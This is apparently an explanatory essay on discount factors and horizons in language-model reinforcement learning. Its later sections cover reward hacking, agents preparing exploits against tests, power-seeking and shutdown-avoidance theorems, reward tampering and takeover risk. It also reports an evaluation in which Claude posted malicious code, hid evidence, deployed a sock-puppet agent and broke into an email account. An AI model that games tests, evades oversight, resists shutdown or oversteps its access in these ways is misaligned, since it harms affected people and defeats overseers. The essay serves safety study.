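If a designer wants to maximise the undiscounted total, leaving out the outer factor is correct and the discount inside Q is the mistake. This mistake also improves performance. In six robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues always got the best total reward with a γ below 1 in the value estimates. Less noise explains part of this. But extra samples of possible next states, which should also reduce noise, made performance significantly worse on four of the six tasks at γ = 1, while at γ = 0.99 they mostly did no harm. This suggests that a value network generalises less well to unfamiliar states when it predicts rewards over a longer horizon.

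### Why language models train without a discount

The mismatch disappears at γ = 1, where the outer factor is also 1. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models use this setting. The model usually gets a single reward at the end.

A discount per token would nearly eliminate that reward. At γ = 0.99, a reward 4,000 tokens away keeps about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ of its weight, and many responses are much longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites an average of about 23,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, and about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns for agents in one software-engineering set-up. Even at γ = 0.9999, the weight of the final reward would be 0.67 after 4,000 tokens, 0.10 after 23,000 and 0.000002 after 131,000.

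Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, argue that training must not discount later tokens, because often only the complete response shows whether the answer is right. They also point out that without discounting, a theoretical guarantee no longer permits any change to the policy. TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, guarantees an improvement as long as each update changes the policy by less than a limit proportional to (1−γ)/γ, which is zero when γ = 1. PPO and its successors still limit the change but treat the size of the limit as a setting to tune.

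Raising γ gradually, as OpenAI did for Dota 2, would delay this problem. Li and colleagues consider the approach impractical for language models because sparse, all-or-nothing rewards make discounted values unstable to estimate.

Many of the error bounds for long horizons, which also look alarming at γ = 1, don't apply here because most language-model methods don't bootstrap. GRPO, a widely used method, has the model write several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The difference is the response's advantage, which every token in the response shares. GRPO has no value estimates, so it can't pass errors in them from one token to the next, but the complete returns it uses are noisy.

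### The end of the episode as the horizon

With γ = 1, rewards count in full until the episode ends and not at all afterwards, so the designer sets the horizon by choosing where the episode ends. If a coding agent's episode ends when its program passes a set of tests, a fault that surfaces a week later has no effect on training unless the tests checked for it or a human grader anticipated it. If the episode covers the whole project instead, the reward for the final result counts in full toward the value of an early design decision.

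The model also has some control over this horizon, since its response ends when it produces an end marker. Designers often add a length limit. ThinkPrune, one of the methods that Yang and colleagues review, gives no reward to responses above a maximum length and lowers that maximum over several rounds of training. A limit like this treats all lengths below it the same, whereas a discount reduces the final reward with each additional token.

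The "time horizon" reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is the length of the tasks that a model can complete at a fixed success rate, such as 50%, measured by the time a person would need. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes this from a task's own horizon, the number of steps it requires. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), differs from both because it describes only the weights in a training objective. It is infinite at γ = 1, but a model trained with that setting still has a finite time horizon, because it fails on long enough tasks.

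### How λ can weaken distant credit

PPO does learn a value function, and programmers usually combine it with generalised advantage estimation. This method starts from the one-step temporal-difference errors, δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), and adds them up with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The number λ, from 0 to 1, blends one-step bootstrapping (λ = 0) with complete observed returns (λ = 1).

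Even without a discount, a λ below 1 can keep a late reward from affecting the advantages of early tokens. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and earns a reward of 1 at the end, and an untrained value function predicts 0.5 throughout. The only error is at the last token, where δ is 0.5. With λ = 1, every token gets an advantage of 0.5. With λ = 0.95, the last token still gets 0.5, but a token 100 places earlier gets 0.003 and the first token gets almost nothing.

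Lowering λ, unlike lowering γ, doesn't change the objective. If V were exact, it would drop as soon as the model made a bad move, and any λ would give the correct advantage on average. While V is still wrong, early tokens get useful credit only to the extent that V has learned which beginnings tend to succeed, and V's errors distort that credit. Setting λ = 1 avoids this but makes the advantage estimates noisier.

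### Discounting as a price on length

When a model gets one reward at the end, a γ slightly below 1 makes long answers less valuable. A correct answer after K tokens is worth γᴷ times the reward, so each extra token lowers that value by roughly 1−γ of the reward, as long as the total discount is small. If a model is right 90% of the time after reasoning for 400 tokens and 88% of the time after 200, the shorter answer has the higher expected value when γ is below about 0.99989.

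| γ | Value of 400 tokens | Value of 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.880 |
| 0.9999 | 0.865 | 0.863 |
| 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.720 |

The longer answer is better for γ above about 0.99989. Below that, training would sacrifice accuracy to save tokens.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues derive the general rule in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. If p is the probability of success and L the average length of the successful responses, then for γ close to 1 the discounted value is approximately

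p × (1 − (1−γ)(L−1)).

As γ approaches 1, the bracket approaches 1 for every policy, so even a small advantage in the success rate p eventually outweighs any difference in length. L matters only when comparing policies with the same p. A Blackwell optimal policy, which is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, therefore has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful responses.

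Only successful responses appear in L. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 at any length, so the discount doesn't reward stopping early on a problem the model can't solve.

The theorem doesn't mean that discounting can shorten answers in practice without reducing accuracy, because two policies rarely have exactly the same success rate. If the 200-token answer in the example were right 89.9% of the time, γ would have to be above 0.999994 to preserve the last tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, and a discount that weak would hardly shorten answers.

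Ayoub and colleagues therefore choose γ by trial, lowering it until training accuracy begins to drop. They also discount only the reasoning, not the final answer or its formatting. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model sometimes left out the tags the checking program needed or dropped zeros from long numbers.

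They trained several models with and without the discount and got these results:

| Model and test | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 217.6 | 170.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125.4 | 108.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491.3 | 385.0 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,263.9 | 800.1 |
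| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,059.9 | 707.6 |

Discounting shortened responses substantially and consistently. The equal accuracy partly reflects selection, because Ayoub and colleagues reported the discounted run with the shortest responses among those that at least matched the undiscounted run's training accuracy, but it also held on separate test problems. Phi-4's gain on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two of 30 problems, so it is weak evidence that shortening reasoning improves it. When the researchers varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, stronger discounting kept shortening responses but could also lower accuracy.

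These responses are also short compared with DeepSeek-R1's 23,000 tokens. The same discount per token would remove far more of the reward at that length, so a designer would need a γ much closer to 1.

### Discounting by turn

Applying a γ of 0.99 once per turn leaves 53% of the final reward's weight over the 64 turns of the software-engineering example. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of training environments for language-model agents, describes three choices of what counts as one action: a token, a complete response or the whole interaction. Treating the whole interaction as a single action makes GRPO easy to use on tasks with several turns, but the episode then has only one step, so γ has no effect and the agent gains nothing by finishing sooner.

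Liu and colleagues tested the effect of γ by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a number-guessing game, treating each response as one action. The agent has to find a number between 1 and 50, and after each guess it is told whether the hidden number is larger or smaller. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess. Lower values of γ led to fewer turns, and the agent's average approached log₂(50), or about 5.6, which they give as the optimum.

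If the correct guess were the only one rewarded, an agent without discounting could guess 1, 2, 3 and so on and still earn the full reward, as long as the game allowed 50 turns. At γ = 0.9, that strategy has an average return of 0.20, compared with 0.67 for binary search. Liu and colleagues note that designers who train with GRPO often get a similar effect by tuning the maximum number of turns.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), an agent that searches the web and takes an average of 23 reasoning steps per task, learned with a decay of this kind. In a successful run of T steps with a final reward of r, step i gets r × γ^(T−i). With γ = 0.95, for example, the first step would get 0.63r in a run of 10 steps and 0.32r in a run of 23, while the last step would always get the full r. Early steps get more credit in short runs than in long ones, which favours efficient searches.

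Kimi-Researcher's factor of γ^(T−i) is the discount in the policy gradient without the outer factor, γⁱ. Including γⁱ gives every step the same factor, γᵀ. Ayoub and colleagues discount in this way when they multiply the reward for a whole response by γᴷ. Both versions favor the shorter of two ways to finish from the same point, but the late steps of long runs keep nearly full weight in Kimi-Researcher's version and lose most of it in the other.

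Kimi-Researcher's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through reinforcement learning. The gain is evidence that the training as a whole worked, but the reward decay was only one part of that training. Moonshot AI also found that an agent able to discard unneeded documents took 30% more steps and performed better, so a shorter search isn't always better.

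### Which turn deserves the credit

A discount sets how much a late result counts, but it doesn't show which turn caused that result. Under GRPO, every turn of a successful run, including the mistakes, gets the same credit. Suppose an agent succeeds at a programming task on 40% of its attempts, and one successful run goes as follows.

| Turn | Chance of success afterwards | Change | Credit under GRPO |
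|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the right file | 0.7 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Deletes a function it needs | 0.2 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| Notices and restores the function | 0.9 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Submits a correct solution | 1.0 | +0.1 | +0.6 |

GRPO would make the deletion more likely next time. This should average out over many runs, because runs with the mistake succeed less often, but the learning signal is very noisy. Zhang reports that agents trained with shared credit can fall into an "echo trap", where they keep repeating the same safe actions.

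The changes in the third column are temporal-difference errors at γ = 1. They add up to 0.6, the advantage of the whole run, so using them as credit moves the reward to the turns responsible for it without discounting. But nobody knows the chance of success after each turn. Zhang's survey covers 56 methods for assigning credit in language-model training up to July 2026, and much of the work on agents consists of ways around this problem.

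A value function can learn to estimate the chance of success at each turn instead of each token. AgentPRM does this with temporal-difference learning and needs about an eighth as much data as a method based on repeated continuations. Bootstrapping over 64 turns should also accumulate less error than bootstrapping over 131,000 tokens. SWEET-RL shows its value function the correct answer during training, which makes the estimates easier to learn, but the agent never sees that answer.

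Other methods compare what happened after similar situations. GiGPO compares what followed in runs that passed through the same state. Memory-R2 (2026) starts new runs from matching states of the agent's memory, and AT²PO (2026) branches a run into a tree and calculates each turn's credit from the results of the branches. Where possible, VPR instead checks intermediate results directly, for instance by executing code.

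Three methods from March 2026 (HCAPO, C3 and CCPO) assign credit after a run has finished. C3 replaces one turn with a default action and has a language model estimate how the run would then have ended. This avoids running the environment again, but the accuracy of the credit depends on the model's estimate.

Zhang proves that a record of the run may not show whether an action helped or did harm. Suppose a hidden coin toss determines which of two tools an agent uses, and every run succeeds. Tool A might always work while tool B works only when the coin selects it, or the reverse might be true. Tool A is better on average in the first case and worse in the second, but both cases produce the same records.

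To find out which case holds, one has to restore the situation as it was before the turn, try both actions and compare the results. This is fairly easy for a mathematics problem but much harder for an agent working on a live website, where the page may have changed since the first attempt.

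## What a longer horizon does to an agent with an imperfect reward

Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 now and causes a loss of D after 500 steps. Its discounted value is 1 − γ⁵⁰⁰D, so the agent avoids it only if D is larger than 1/γ⁵⁰⁰. This threshold is about 152 at γ = 0.99 and 1.65 at γ = 0.999. If the loss is 100, the agent takes the action at γ = 0.99 but avoids it at the longer horizon of γ = 0.999.

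Both thresholds apply only if the reward includes the whole loss. If it includes only a tenth of the loss, because the designer's sensors cover one of ten affected places, the thresholds rise to about 1,520 and 16.5. If it includes none of the loss, the agent takes the action at every γ.

### When it pays to prepare an exploit

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.5 per step for honest work, but a flaw in the reward function would let it get 1 per step instead. The agent can use the flaw only after k steps of preparation, during which it gets no reward. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might first have to find the test files and work out how to change them.

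Honest work is worth 0.5/(1−γ), and preparing is worth γᵏ/(1−γ). The agent therefore prepares exactly when γᵏ > 0.5, which means that k is less than the half-life, the delay after which a reward has lost half its weight. If the preparation succeeds only with probability p and the agent otherwise returns to honest work, its average reward afterwards is (1+p)/2 per step, so it prepares exactly when γᵏ(1+p) > 1.

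| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after 500 steps that outweighs a gain of 1 now | 152 | 1.65 |
| The same, if the reward records a tenth of the loss | 1,520 | 16.5 |
| Preparation worth doing, if it always works | under 69 steps | under 693 steps |
| Preparation worth doing, if it works half the time | up to 40 steps | up to 405 steps |

An exploit earns reward by definition, but a later harm reduces the reward only if the designer anticipated it. Raising the discount factor γ therefore makes more exploits worth pursuing, while making the agent more careful only about harms that the reward includes.

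A low γ isn't safe either, because the agent then ignores late harms, and because many exploits need little preparation. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes a system that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick, so it learned to stand the brick on end.

Fixing flaws quickly reduces the agent's incentive to work toward exploiting them. Suppose a flaw takes 50 steps to reach and the agent can exploit it for m steps before someone fixes it and the agent has to return to honest work. Preparing to exploit the flaw is worthwhile only if m is at least 106 at γ = 0.99, or at least 53 at γ = 0.999. Even without discounting, m has to be above 50.

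Most language models are trained with γ = 1, so the half-life is infinite and only the end of the episode limits the horizon. With the same rewards over an episode of T steps, preparing for k steps earns more if T − k > 0.5T, which means k < T/2. In a 64-turn episode, up to 31 turns of preparation would be worthwhile. If the only reward comes at the end, preparation sacrifices no reward as long as it fits into the episode.

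These calculations assume that the agent has already learned about the flaw. An agent that explores at random would almost never find one particular sequence of 30 unrewarded actions. A language model may find the sequence by reasoning from the many things it learned in pretraining about test programs and file permissions.

### Stand-ins for the far future

A learner can use a current predictor of a distant outcome instead of waiting for the outcome itself. A bootstrapping agent does this with V(s′), its estimate of the reward still to come. This estimate predicts only future reward, so if the reward leaves out a late harm, even a perfect V(s′) will too.

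The other kind of stand-in is a short-term measure that predicts the outcome the designer cares about. Companies that test changes to a website need one, because a typical test lasts about a week and they want to know the effect after months or years. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, uses the term "proxy metric" for a single short-term measure that may indicate long-term effects. A surrogate index predicts the long-term outcome from one or more of these measures and background information about the users.

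The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed the method. The company first takes older data that contain both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome, and fits a formula that predicts one from the other. It then runs a short experiment, applies the formula to the users with and without the change, and compares the average predictions. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three conditions for this to give the correct long-term effect:

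- Among users with the same background, who gets the change has nothing to do with how they would have behaved anyway. Random assignment ensures this.
- Once the short-term measures and the background are known, knowing whether a user got the change tells you nothing more about the long-term outcome. This is the surrogacy condition.
- The short-term measures predict the outcome in the same way in the older data and in the experiment.

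A Bellman update relies on very similar conditions. The next state s′ is the short-term measure, and the Markov property is the surrogacy condition, since the action must give no further information about later rewards once s′ is known. The third condition corresponds to the agent still following the policy under which it learned V, in an unchanged environment.

Optimising the short-term measure can break its link to the long-term outcome. Suppose a news site's records show that readers who open one more article per week are 2 percentage points more likely to still be subscribed after a year. The site then trains a recommender to maximise articles opened. The recommender learns to use misleading headlines, which add three articles per week, so the index predicts a gain of 6 points. But readers feel cheated, and subscriptions fall by 4 points. The headlines affect subscriptions through disappointment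 as well as through the number of articles opened, which violates the surrogacy condition.

The old records were correct, but they came from a time when readers opened more articles mainly because the articles were good. An algorithm that searches for the largest predicted gain will tend to find the changes whose effect the index overestimates most.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) uses the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where short-term engagement rises and long-term retention falls. It also describes errors caused by hidden factors. If having more free time, for example, leads readers both to open more articles and to subscribe, the surrogate index exaggerates the benefit of getting people to open more articles. This can happen even when the change being tested affects subscriptions only through the number of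 articles opened.

Surrogate indices can still be useful in practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examined 200 tests at Netflix. It names novelty, user fatigue and clickbait as reasons short-term and long-term effects can differ, but concludes that running more, shorter tests is probably worth the loss of reliability. However, a company that picks among a few hundred changes optimizes the index much less strongly than an algorithm that searches for whatever raises it most.

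*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers a company should target, judged by revenue over 18 months. A rule trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice, but a rule trained on a surrogate index did. From the second month on, the index's estimates of the average effect were also indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. Early revenue was therefore a poor target in this case, but the result does not show that pursuing it did any harm.

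### Why most reward functions favour open options

The delayed exploit depends on a particular flaw in a particular reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, looked for incentives that most reward functions have in common. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

power(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

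The average runs over many possible reward functions R, and V* is the best value the agent could reach under each. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

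The main argument works by swapping rewards between states. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can enter a left room or a right room, and the right room offers everything the left room does and more. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of matching states in the two rooms gives a reward function that makes going right better. This pairs each reward function that favours left with one that favours right, so among all the ways of distributing the same rewards over the states, going left is better in no more cases than going right.

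This result holds at every γ, but it requires the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, including the timing, which Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. A second result covers many more environments but applies only at γ = 1, by which they mean that the agent maximises its average reward. In that case, only the states where the agent ends up matter. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so under most ways of distributing the rewards, some other final state is better.

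In the two-room example, the agent can stay forever in four places: shutdown, one state in the left room and two in the right room. Shutdown is the best of these for at most a quarter of the ways to distribute the rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves this bound, which is stronger than the original theorem's bound of one half. It adds that in a larger environment such as Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

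A simple calculation shows how the horizon affects this. An agent can shut down, or it can walk through a one-way corridor of k states and then settle in whichever of nine rooms it likes best. All rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1. After multiplying all values by 1−γ, shutdown is worth its own reward. Walking is worth a weighted average, with a weight of 1−γᵏ on the corridor, where rewards average 0.5, and γᵏ on the best room, which averages 0.9. A random number between 0 and 1 exceeds x with probability 1−x, so the share of reward functions that favour shutdown is

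1 − (0.5(1−γᵏ) + 0.9γᵏ) = 0.5 − 0.4γᵏ.

| γ | Favour shutdown, rooms 1 step away | Favour shutdown, rooms 500 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 10.4% | 49.7% |
| 0.999 | 10.0% | 26% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Even a short-sighted agent usually has a reason to keep options that are close. Options 500 steps away hardly affect an agent's choice at γ = 0.99 but affect it strongly at γ = 0.999.

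### What the theorem leaves open

Turner and colleagues prove their results for optimal policies in finite MDPs, and they acknowledge that learned policies in complex environments are rarely optimal. They only conjecture that agents with γ near 1 would gather resources at the expense of others. They think it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking, but they note that designers don't pick reward functions at random.

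Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that the theorem doesn't support the conclusion that AI agents would disempower humanity. One of his objections is that avoiding shutdown is very different from taking over. Power in the theorem's sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an agent could want it in order to help people. He also notes that people find money useful for many purposes, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. In terms of the first calculation, their goals take the harm D into account.

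Thorstad also challenges the counting by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the example with nine rooms, a Dreamland of 90 states would contain the best state for 90 out of 99 reward functions at γ = 1, so by the same counting argument about 91% of agents would choose to go there. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, then we can't use the number of states to predict what the agent will do about shutdown either.

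This is a strong objection to treating the share of reward functions as a probability. But many actual rewards give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, however many other reward functions do the same. An agent that expects a reward of 1 per step while it runs and nothing afterwards would lose 1/(1−γ) by shutting down. To keep running, it would give up as much as 100 in other rewards at γ = 0.99, and as much as 1,000 at γ = 0.999. However, the learner calculates no loss from shutting down if it adds the estimated value of the last state, as it would at a time limit set only for convenience.

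### Agents that intervene in their own reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts from an ambiguity in what a reward refers to. Suppose a supervisor presses a button to reward a warehouse robot whenever the shelves are tidy. The robot could conclude that tidy shelves bring the reward, or that the button press does. Both explanations fit all its data as long as only the supervisor presses the button. They differ on whether the robot would get the reward by pressing the button itself, so a robot that plans well has a reason to try.

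The condition for preparing an exploit also applies to this experiment. If the experiment takes one step without reward and the robot gives the second explanation a probability of p, the experiment is worthwhile when γ(1+p) > 1. This requires p to be above about 1% at γ = 0.99, but only above about 0.1% at γ = 0.999. A longer horizon therefore makes it worthwhile to test explanations that the robot considers very unlikely.

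However, this argument requires that the agent loses little by failing. If the supervisor switches the robot off for good after a failed attempt, p has to be above 0.5/γ, which is slightly more than 50% at either discount factor. The argument is therefore much stronger for an agent that can experiment unnoticed or is capable enough to be confident of success.

An agent that controls its own reward also has an incentive to keep that control. If it earns 1 per step and people have a 0.1% chance per step of taking back control, lowering that chance to 0.01% raises the value of its position from 91 to 99 at γ = 0.99, but from 500 to 909 at γ = 0.999. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes a competition between people and a sufficiently advanced agent, which ends with the agent using up the energy that people need to grow food. Cohen and Hutter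 wrote in The Decoder that deploying such an agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

The conclusion depends on assumptions, and Cohen asks whether researchers could design advanced agents for which those assumptions don't hold. Cohen and colleagues discuss several approaches, including short-sighted agents, agents that imitate people and agents that avoid risk, but have concerns about each.

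In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose an agent that judges all future outcomes by its current reward function. If such an agent could rewrite the function to give a reward of 1 on every step, it would gain nothing by doing so, because it would still judge those steps by the current function. This deals with changes to the function, but the robot with the button has a different problem because it doesn't know what its reward refers to.

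A more basic objection is that a trained network need not pursue reward at all. Cohen describes an agent that forms hypotheses about its reward and plans to get more of it, but policy-gradient training only makes actions that came before a high reward more likely. The resulting network may contain no representation of the reward, and if it never tampered with the reward in training, it was never reinforced for doing so. The podcast Hear This Idea lists "Is reward really the optimisation target?" among the topics of its interview with Cohen.

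An agent that doesn't pursue its reward signal may still pursue something undesirable. Thorstad cites an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. In places with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests, pursuing something that had been correlated with reward in training. Such cases count against the prediction that trained agents will seize their own reward signal, but not against the broader concern about unwanted goals. If an agent happens to find an exploit during training, the update reinforces the exploit whether or not the network represents the reward.

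### The proposal to restrict long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, extend the argument from reinforcement learning to long-term planning agents in general. They propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

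One argument for banning capable agents instead of requiring tests is that tests are unlikely to reveal their dangerous tendencies. Suppose an agent can cheat during a test and earn 1, after which the testers shut it down, or it can work honestly for 0.5 per step. Honest work is worth more at any γ above 0.5, so even a fairly short-sighted agent would pass if it knew it was being tested, and it could still cheat later, when nobody is checking.

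A regulator would have trouble defining "long-term". The discount factor doesn't help, because most language models train at γ = 1 whether their episodes last a minute or a day, and a developer can change γ without changing the agent's preferences by redefining what counts as a step. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, which regulators could observe more easily than planning horizons. But these sequences don't always show how far ahead an agent plans. An agent may work alone for days after learning from rewards for each small step, or plan far ahead even though it needs approval for every step.

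### Longer tasks and Christiano's warning

Longer tasks can give an agent more chances to cheat, so a higher rate of reward hacking in them isn't enough to show that the agent is more willing to cheat. If each step has a 0.1% chance of offering a usable flaw, an agent will meet at least one in 6% of tasks with 64 steps and 47% of tasks with 640 steps. An agent that always takes the first opportunity would therefore seem much less honest in the longer tasks. A useful test would keep the flaw the same, vary the number of steps needed to reach it, and count how often the agent cheats when it has the chance.

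One recent case shows an agent taking several unrewarded steps towards a goal. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude by the UK government's AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. When the code's maintainers got in the way, it hid evidence of what it had done and set up a second agent that posed as a user and argued for the change. It also broke into a maintainer's email account.

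None of this would have earned a reward until the challenge was complete, so it fits the pattern of a delayed exploit. The case also weakens Thorstad's argument that language models are unlikely to pursue badly specified goals in harmful ways because they understand morality well. His evidence includes a conversation in which GPT-4o refused to give people tumours to speed up cancer research. A model can give the right answer in a conversation and still act differently during a long task. But Thorstad's point about scale stands, because breaking into an email account is very far from disempowering humanity.

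Paul Christiano discussed the case in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent the method of training language models on human ratings, and joined OpenAI's board in September. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened his lectures by warning of a high risk that AI will take over within three years. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and people can no longer stop them. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

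Christiano explains his reasoning most clearly in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026). First, AI systems may soon be able to do all the research needed to build better ones. He thinks that algorithms could then improve more within six months than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Second, developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks "in pursuit of misaligned goals correlated with reward". He considers recent incidents evidence that this risk is more than theoretical.

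He also doubts that developers would notice the problem in time or be able to respond. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his observation that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour. He thinks developers should stop training larger and smarter models now, until they have the means to slow down safely later.

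Christiano's estimates are rough. In September he gave a 4% risk over one year and 15% over three, and said these weren't the output of a precise model. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from a week after the lectures began, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. The "coin flip" is harder to compare with the September figures because it assumes that nobody slows development.

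His argument requires training to produce goals that make a takeover worthwhile. It doesn't require most reward functions to favour power, or agents to care about the reward signal itself. An agent whose episodes last a few hours gets no reward in training for control it gains weeks later. Its goals would therefore have to make a takeover worthwhile within a single episode or concern outcomes after the episode ends.

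## Short-horizon training as a safeguard, and where it fails

An agent learns to prepare an exploit over many steps only if training passes the later reward back to the preparatory steps. Setting γ to 0 prevents this, but an agent that learns only from its next reward won't do any useful preparation either. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose training with γ = 0 and having an overseer supply the missing foresight.

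### An overseer's forecast in place of a learned value

An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest value of

r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)].

MONA removes the second term and adds the overseer's approval:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer, who can be a person or another model, gives it without seeing what the action leads to. Both V and approval are about the future, but V comes from rewards that actually arrived, including rewards from unnoticed exploits, while approval is based only on what the overseer expects.

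The earlier coding agent earns 0.5 per step for honest work and nothing while it prepares an exploit. Under MONA, it takes the first preparatory step only if the overseer's approval for that step is more than 0.5 higher than for honest work. The overseer can therefore prevent the exploit without recognising it, as long as searching for the test files doesn't look much more useful than writing the program.

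Farquhar and colleagues express this in terms of control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. In their diagram, arrows lead from the agent's action to everything it affects, and a control incentive exists where a path of arrows runs from the action, through the thing in question, to a reward that the objective counts. For an ordinary agent, such paths run through all later states and rewards. MONA's objective doesn't count later rewards, so the agent has control incentives only over the action's immediate result, reward and approval.

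In practice, the change is small. The training program cuts each recorded run into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward, and then trains as usual.

### Why a good enough forecast makes one step enough

The idea that foresight can be built into the reward is older than MONA. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies reward shaping, in which a designer adds bonuses to help an agent learn. With a careless bonus, such as 1 for every step towards a goal and no penalty for stepping away, an agent can earn more by walking back and forth than by reaching the goal.

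The safe kind of bonus starts from a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term after it, which leaves −Φ(s₀) if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. This total depends only on where the agent starts, so it shifts the return of every policy equally and doesn't change which policy is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal.

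Now let the potential be the true optimal value, V*. The average shaped reward for an action is then

r(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

which is 0 for the best action and negative for every worse one. An agent that looks at nothing but this immediate reward acts optimally. MONA with a perfect forecast works in the same way. Its approval is γE[V*(s′)], and it can leave out V*(s) because that term is the same for every action in a state.

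When the potential is less accurate, a one-step agent and an ordinary agent can behave differently. The table shows the shaped rewards in state A of the two-state example at γ = 0.9.

| Potential of A and B | Rest | Invest | One-step choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.51 and 18.35 (optimal values) | −0.65 | 0 | invest |
| 10 and 15.26 (values if the agent always rests) | 0 | 3.74 | invest |
| 10 and 10 (no benefit from B) | 0 | −1 | rest |

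An ordinary agent with γ = 0.9 would eventually invest in all three cases, because it also counts the later bonuses, and they cancel out. A one-step agent doesn't count them, so if the forecast is wrong, its behaviour stays wrong.

The second row is more encouraging. An overseer who would always rest can still recognise that B is a better place to be, and the agent that follows this forecast invests, whereas an agent that imitated the overseer would rest forever. Following the forecast is one round of policy iteration. Farquhar and colleagues use the policy improvement theorem to prove that, in general, if approval is the value of continuing as some expert would, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert.

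Reward tweaking, Tessler and Mannor's method for making short-sighted agents act far-sightedly, uses the same formula when γ = 0. But their reward network learns from total rewards in recorded behaviour, so it could learn the value of an exploit just as V does. To work as a safeguard, the method needs a forecast from another source.

### Ten copies of the same test

The first experiment had two steps. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it, then wrote a program to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of the ten tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

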